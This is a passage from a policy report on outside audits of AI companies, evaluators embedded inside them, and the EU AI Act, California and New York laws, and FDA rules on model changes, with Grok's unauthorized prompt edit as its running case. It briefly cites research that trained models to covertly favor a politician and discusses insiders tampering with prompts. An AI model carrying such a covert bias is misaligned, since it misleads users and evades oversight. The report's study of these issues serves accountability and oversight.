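| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware attestation; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Very little, beyond well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new ways to cheat |

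Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call the cost figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

When a company blames a rogue employee, the important difference is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 auditor could confirm that an edit had no approval on file and could notice that staff often skipped review, but would assume that the company is not actively lying, which is the point in dispute. Level 3 auditors should detect most concealment, though a very suspicious outsider would still not rely on them when the stakes were extremely high. Only level 4 is meant to rule out serious deception by the company.

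An investigation of one incident can be much narrower than these audits. The levels describe how much confidence an audit gives about a whole company, including models it may be hiding. An examiner looking into one prompt edit needs the powers of a level 3 auditor, but perhaps only over a few dozen people's records for a few weeks. Such an investigation seems achievable now if the company agrees, though it would still miss an order that left no record and that nobody would admit to.

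### When an audit goes out of date

An auditor who finished examining Grok in June 2025 would have reported on a prompt that xAI replaced over the July 4 weekend. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. The software around a checkpoint can change while the checkpoint stays the same, and even a modest change can make the system more dangerous.

They want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as it changes:

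- governance and safety culture, once or twice a year;
- training runs, releases and serious incidents, whenever they happen;
- the live configuration and the behavior of the programming interface, continuously and by machine, with an alert when something departs from what the auditors approved.

Each audit would list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and a set of filters, and would lapse automatically if any of them changed. Some certificates in aviation and information security already work roughly like this.

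Deciding which changes should trigger an outside review is hard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold. Reviewing every prompt edit would overwhelm auditors with trivial ones, but reviewing only changes that sharply increased dangerous abilities would have missed the edit that set off the "white genocide" replies. A procedural trigger would be easier to apply. Any change that reached users without a recorded approval, including an emergency fix still unreviewed after a week, would go to the auditor regardless of its content.

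Continuous checks also help auditors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which they study a company's best-known product and miss a riskier one elsewhere. Auditors of the public version of Claude, for example, could easily have missed Anthropic's contractor platforms, which ran for almost a year without filters against biological weapons.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

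Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing rules for outside review. Its scaling policy requires an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and its redactions would keep readers from judging its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers and can request a review at other times. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures but does not judge the results.

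METR has done several of these reviews. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the February 2026 report, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Publishing this disagreement shows that METR has at least some independence.

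Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help competitors speed up their own work. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Because of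 the redactions, readers of the report had to trust METR's judgment of material they could not see.

OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit beginning in early December:

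- OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.
- OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may say if they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the program fell far short of that promise.

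*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has decent reasons behind it, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, but it would matter a great deal in an investigation. Suppose an engineer told an evaluator that an executive had ordered a prompt edit by phone, leaving no written trace. The evaluator could publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, which might alert a careful reader.

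Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an exercise it ran in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI did not take part.

Embedded evaluators mostly study whether models are dangerous or deceptive. Nobody has announced an arrangement for them to investigate who changed a prompt, but their approach could extend to that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims by the developer, and "an employee made this change without permission" is such a claim. An evaluator who already has a desk and a laptop at the company and knows some of the staff could also start work the same morning, before messages disappear.

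Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* promises a policy proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support the funding, access and independence of evaluators inside companies. The proposal could usefully also cover what happens after an incident, when a company has the strongest reason to restrict all three.

### Secrecy, payment and insider defenses

Companies' first objection is that auditors might leak secrets, which is a real danger because a training method can be very valuable to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises with monitored devices, or letting a small team see material that it may describe only in summary. Corporate buyers already use such teams to inspect rivals they may acquire. Secrecy is a much weaker objection when auditors are examining a prompt edit, since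 the disputed text may be one sentence and xAI had already promised to publish its prompts.

Payment can also create a conflict of interest, because an auditor whose fee does not depend on the findings may still want the company to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15%, which could be hard to meet with so few leading AI companies. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on ways to arrange this by the end of 2026.

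METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, although the companies supply computing. The evaluators still depend on the companies, which can decline to invite them back if their findings are unwelcome. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding this work. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has staff and money that a small nonprofit lacks, but it earns money from the spread of AI, so it may not be a good choice to investigate an AI company's incidents. A board committee or a regulator could instead appoint the investigator from a list agreed in advance.

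The third objection is that an audit report could teach the next rogue employee how to get around the controls. But after an incident, at least one person already knows how, and the company should be fixing the weakness. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. That is reasonable if the delay has a fixed limit.

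For routine reporting, Delaney and colleagues propose a confidential annex that would describe a company's defenses against insiders to regulators, while the public would get a summary of the risks from misbehavior by the company's AI models. They designed the annex to fit the reports on internal AI use that some laws already require. Regulators could then compare companies and notice if hundreds of people at one of them could edit a live prompt.

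An annex is still the company's own account of its defenses. An auditor could test it, for example by comparing the number of people said to have access with the live access list, and publish one sentence on whether the annex was accurate. That sentence would be of almost no use to a malicious insider. If the company later blamed a rogue employee, the regulator would already have a dated description of the controls that the employee had supposedly bypassed.

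## What the law requires when a model is changed

Evaluators inside an AI company see what the company agrees to show them. A regulator can demand records, but only to enforce a law. AI laws contain many more rules about the effects of a change to a model than about who may make it.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed of these rules. It entered into force in August 2024, applies in stages, and binds any company that offers an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Almost all its rules on changes concern high-risk systems, which are AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot normally falls outside this class. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its published Q&A on the Act that "in principle" an AI system can evolve without legal consequences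 unless it is high-risk. It also cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

### Substantial modification

A company that develops a high-risk system and offers it under its own name is the system's provider. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, logging and human oversight. A substantial modification is a later change that makes this assessment out of date. The current definition is in Article 3(23), as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change must be "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment, and it must either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

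The definition does not mention permission, so the same test applies to an engineer's unauthorized edit as to a change the board approved. The unauthorized edit meets the first half of the test because nobody planned for it in the assessment. A provider that blames a rogue employee therefore still has to find out whether its system complies. That explanation could affect any fine, because a regulator setting one must consider whether the breach was intentional and what technical and organizational measures the company had in place.

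*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the customer already using it. The article exempts systems that keep learning after release, if the provider settled the changes in advance and described them in its technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note in the same edition, describes such systems as adapting automatically, so a company that retrains its model by hand every quarter may not qualify. The company probably doesn't need the exemption, though, because retraining that it planned in the first assessment isn't a substantial modification unless the system's purpose changes.

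In most of the sensitive areas, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need a notified body, an independent organization authorized by a government to certify them. After the body certifies the technical documentation, the provider must tell it about any intended change that could affect compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. This is the closest the Act comes to outside approval of individual changes.

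The notified body must also examine proposed changes to the company's quality management system, which includes its procedure for approving modifications. An executive who wanted to abolish that procedure would first need the body's approval. Providers that assess themselves have no equivalent check.

### When a customer changes the system

A customer can become the provider by modifying what it bought. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen. The customer may put its own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose and takes on all of a provider's duties.

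The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help its successor. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, requires it to supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. A company does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot developers therefore have a good reason to put this prohibition in their terms.

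### Records of changes and logs of use

The Act's main rules on change control are in *Article 17*. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written quality management system that includes procedures for managing modifications and keeping records, and sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, any changes planned in advance, relevant changes over the system's life, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

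An investigator would therefore find a written process, a history of versions and some signatures. The Act does not require the company to record who requested, proposed or approved each change, and it contains no two-person rule. As worded, Article 17 would allow a procedure in which one engineer approves prompt edits alone. The Commission's answers confirm that the Act requires no particular internal governance beyond this accountability framework for high-risk systems. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which describes outside hackers much better than employees.

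The logs required by the European Commission's *Article 12* record how a system runs, so the Act's logging rule doesn't fill this gap. The logs must capture events that help identify a risk or a possible substantial modification, and events that help with monitoring after release. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the logs must also identify the people who verified the results, but no similar rule covers the people who edit the software.

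If Grok had been a high-risk system in May 2025, a log kept under Article 12 of the EU AI Act might have shown when its answers changed, and perhaps that the servers had loaded a new prompt. Article 12 would not have required the log to show whose account was used to edit the prompt.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which reproduces the article. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Some faults last longer than that. If a high-risk system had a gap like the eleven-month one in Anthropic's contractor filters, and staff found it only at the end, the company could lawfully have deleted the logs from the first five months. The logging articles do not require logs to be tamper-evident.

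### Dates, standards and guidelines

None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 43, but that article has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

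A system on sale before its compliance date is exempt until someone makes "significant changes" to its design, and so are later units of the same model. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the same disputed concept also decides whether older systems must comply. A vendor that released a hiring tool in November 2027 would have a strong motive to describe every later update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

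In July 2026 BSI announced the publication of EN 18286, a European standard for the quality management systems that Article 17 requires (*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). The law firm CMS's account of the 2025 draft, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, explains that the standard's legal effect depends on the EU citing it in its Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard can presume that it meets the corresponding rules.

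The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, but sets no deadline. Guidance on monitoring systems after release is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already issued guidance. Its *Conformity assessment guideline* has a section on assessment after a substantial modification, and its *Quality management system guideline* covers change management.

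### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

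The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so OpenAI can fine-tune one of its models repeatedly without legally creating a new one. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If they don't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Their duties as a provider cover only the modification.

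Few customers will come close. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. The run processes 150 million tokens and requires about 6.3 × 10^19 operations. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is 3.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 500 times as many.

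Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Lamerton and Roger trained models to covertly favor a politician using only about 60,000 conversations. A customer who did the same to a large open model would not become its provider under this test.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Signatories commit to guarding against insider threats, which includes running background checks on staff who could access unreleased weights and checking training data for tampering. A signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case that the risks are acceptable must update its report to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, before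 releasing the change. These commitments concern models and their weights, so they would rarely apply to an edit to a system prompt.

### A political line in a chatbot's prompt

If the company behind a popular chatbot secretly added a line to its system prompt that favored one political party, the rules on substantial modification would not apply, because the chatbot is not high-risk.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to influence an election or how people vote. A company that added a secret instruction to its chatbot's prompt for that reason could still argue that the chatbot's intended purpose had not changed. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation, and a secret instruction appears in none of these. A regulator could argue that the prompt itself reveals the purpose, but the company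 would have the easier case on the wording. The Act's ban on manipulative AI is no easier to apply, since it requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may require more if the chatbot is part of a very large platform such as X. These platforms must assess risks to elections and public debate every year, and again before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its service. A one-line edit to a chatbot's instructions is hardly a new feature, but a platform that left those instructions out of its yearly assessment would have to explain why.

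The AI Office now has much of the power that an outside examiner would have needed to check xAI's May 2025 statement. Under the Digital Omnibus, it supervises chatbots that companies build on their own models and AI inside very large platforms. It can copy records, question staff, demand explanations of a system and order a company to preserve documents. A company that refuses an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Eduverse's summary of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, puts the maximum fine for misleading information at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. A company that falsely blamed a rogue employee would therefore risk more by saying so to the AI Office than to reporters.

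These powers exist to enforce the AI Act, and a political slant in an ordinary chatbot may not breach it. The office's inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, but they can inspect remotely.

Some prompt edits could immediately break the law. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers a general image tool if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus lists "safe prompt design" as a possible safeguard, so an employee who deleted the instruction against such images from a tool's prompt might put the company in breach, unless its other safeguards were adequate.

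### A fine-tune of a hiring tool

The Act works better on a vendor whose software ranks job applicants and who fine-tunes it every few months on recent hiring decisions. Hiring is a high-risk use, so from December 2, 2027 the vendor would go through these steps:

1. Check whether the first assessment planned for this fine-tune. The vendor might have described the data it would use and promised that the gap between the rates at which the tool shortlists men and women would stay under five percentage points.
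2. Test the new version. If the gap is three points, the change is within the plan, and the vendor records it and releases the update.
3. If the gap is eight points, the change is outside the plan and probably affects compliance. The vendor must fix the model or carry out a new assessment, which an eight-point gap might well fail.

The vendor's own staff do all of this. Regulators might see the test reports only if they ask for them, perhaps years later, but a signed report would then show who was responsible for the tests.

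If an employer fine-tunes the tool on its own hiring records and the change is substantial, the employer becomes the provider. Many employers would be unprepared for this role, and some would not realize they had taken it on.

### A silent checkpoint swap

The EU AI Act does not require a company to tell users when it replaces the weights behind a consumer chatbot and keeps the product's name. The company must keep the model's technical documentation current, so the AI Office could learn of the change by requesting the documentation. Developers who build on the model are entitled to some information about it.

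Developers that rent their models have a harder problem. Suppose the hiring vendor rents its model from an AI company, which then replaces the checkpoint. This changes the vendor's high-risk system. Article 3(23) covers changes to the system regardless of who makes them, so the vendor may have to reassess a modification that it didn't make and may not have noticed.

Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus added suppliers of AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines. The Act does not explicitly require the supplier to announce a new checkpoint, so a careful vendor would write that into the agreement and ask for a pinned version. A small vendor may struggle to get such terms from a large AI company.

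### California and New York

Two American states regulate the largest AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Delaney and colleagues describe the two texts as substantially identical and point out that neither sets a minimum standard for the framework.

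SB 53 has two provisions on model changes. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. It must also explain how it decides that a model has been modified enough to need a new public report. Letting developers define a substantial modification themselves avoids the EU's arguments over wording, but it also lets them choose any threshold, as long as they publish their criteria and follow them.

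California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include unauthorized modification of a model's weights, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The table compares the reporting deadlines, which generally start when the company learns of the incident.

| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
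| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

xAI published its statement about the "white genocide" replies within two days, sooner than most of these rules demand. But probably none of them would have required a report, because the edit changed a prompt and caused no physical harm. The EU's category of breaches of fundamental rights law comes closest, and the high-risk rules would not have covered Grok.

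SB 53's whistleblower protection is similarly limited. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The law probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reports a call from the owner about a political line in the prompt, because the engineer is unlikely to have that kind of job and the call doesn't involve a catastrophic danger.

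The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial danger to public health or safety. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the engineer would have to show reasonable grounds to believe that the order breached the Act.

### Planned changes to medical AI

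The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. Congress gave it clear authority in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, which the maker of a medical device submits along with its application to sell the device. The FDA's guidance for AI, which it finalized in December 2024, calls for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
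- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the standard each one must meet;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. In its plan, the company could commit to testing every version on 2,000 scans that were not used to develop the model, and to releasing a version only if it detects at least 92% of the strokes without raising more false alarms. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can release any version that passes without applying again. The plan would not cover a version that detects 91% of the strokes, or a new feature that looks for tumors.

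The EU's exemption for planned changes is based on the same idea, but the FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale, while the vendor of a hiring tool in the EU assesses its own. FDA review takes time and expertise, and a regulator could not do it for every chatbot, but the approach seems reasonable for systems that decide who gets a job or a loan.

The FDA's Part 11 rule, issued in 1997, covers the electronic records that companies keep to satisfy the agency. It requires time-stamped audit trails showing who created, modified or deleted those records, and new entries may not hide old ones. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would enforce some parts of the rule selectively, including the audit trail requirement. The rule covers records about a device, not every edit to the device's software, but a similar rule for system prompts and weights would require companies to record much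 of what Article 12 leaves out.

### Vagueness and burden

Critics of the EU's threshold complain that nobody can tell in advance which changes cross it. The Act's wording is inconsistent, since Article 3(23) covers changes by which compliance is "affected" and Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" it. Almost any edit to a language model's prompt may affect its accuracy, so the recital's wording would cover nearly every change. Only the article is binding, and a provider who follows it can test the new version and keep using it if the results hold up. It is still unclear how large a drop in accuracy counts.

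The division of roles is also uncertain. ICTLC, a law firm, calls the line between companies that develop, distribute and integrate AI "blurry", especially when someone reuses or modifies a general-purpose model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds real supply chains far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) sorts the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, but one firm can easily be several of these at once.

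The compute threshold for general-purpose models is a more precise rule, but it misses small fine-tunes that greatly change a model's behavior. A test based on effects is harder to apply but measures what matters. Providers can also reduce the uncertainty by planning changes in advance with numerical limits, as makers of medical devices do. A plan that merely reserved the right to edit the prompt should not qualify, because Annex IV requires the provider to explain how the system will continue to comply.

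The other common complaint is that compliance costs too much. The Omnibus acknowledges that the burden was heavier than expected and attributes this to late standards and authorities. A company that updates its product every day could not carry out a full assessment each time, but most daily edits will not affect compliance, and most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Small companies can also use simplified documentation. These features make compliance cheaper but weaken the law, because the company that made a change decides whether it is substantial, and if it decides wrongly, outsiders may not notice until someone is harmed.

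The burden could also delay good changes. Suppose the hiring vendor discovers that its tool ranks older applicants too low and retrains it to fix this. The definition, read literally, covers changes that improve compliance as well as those that worsen it. The vendor would therefore need a new assessment before releasing an unplanned fix, although Article 20 requires providers to correct a non-compliant system immediately. The vendor could switch the tool off in the meantime or include such corrections in its original plan. The Commission could remove the problem in its guidelines by treating a change that only restores compliance as a correction rather than a substantial modification.
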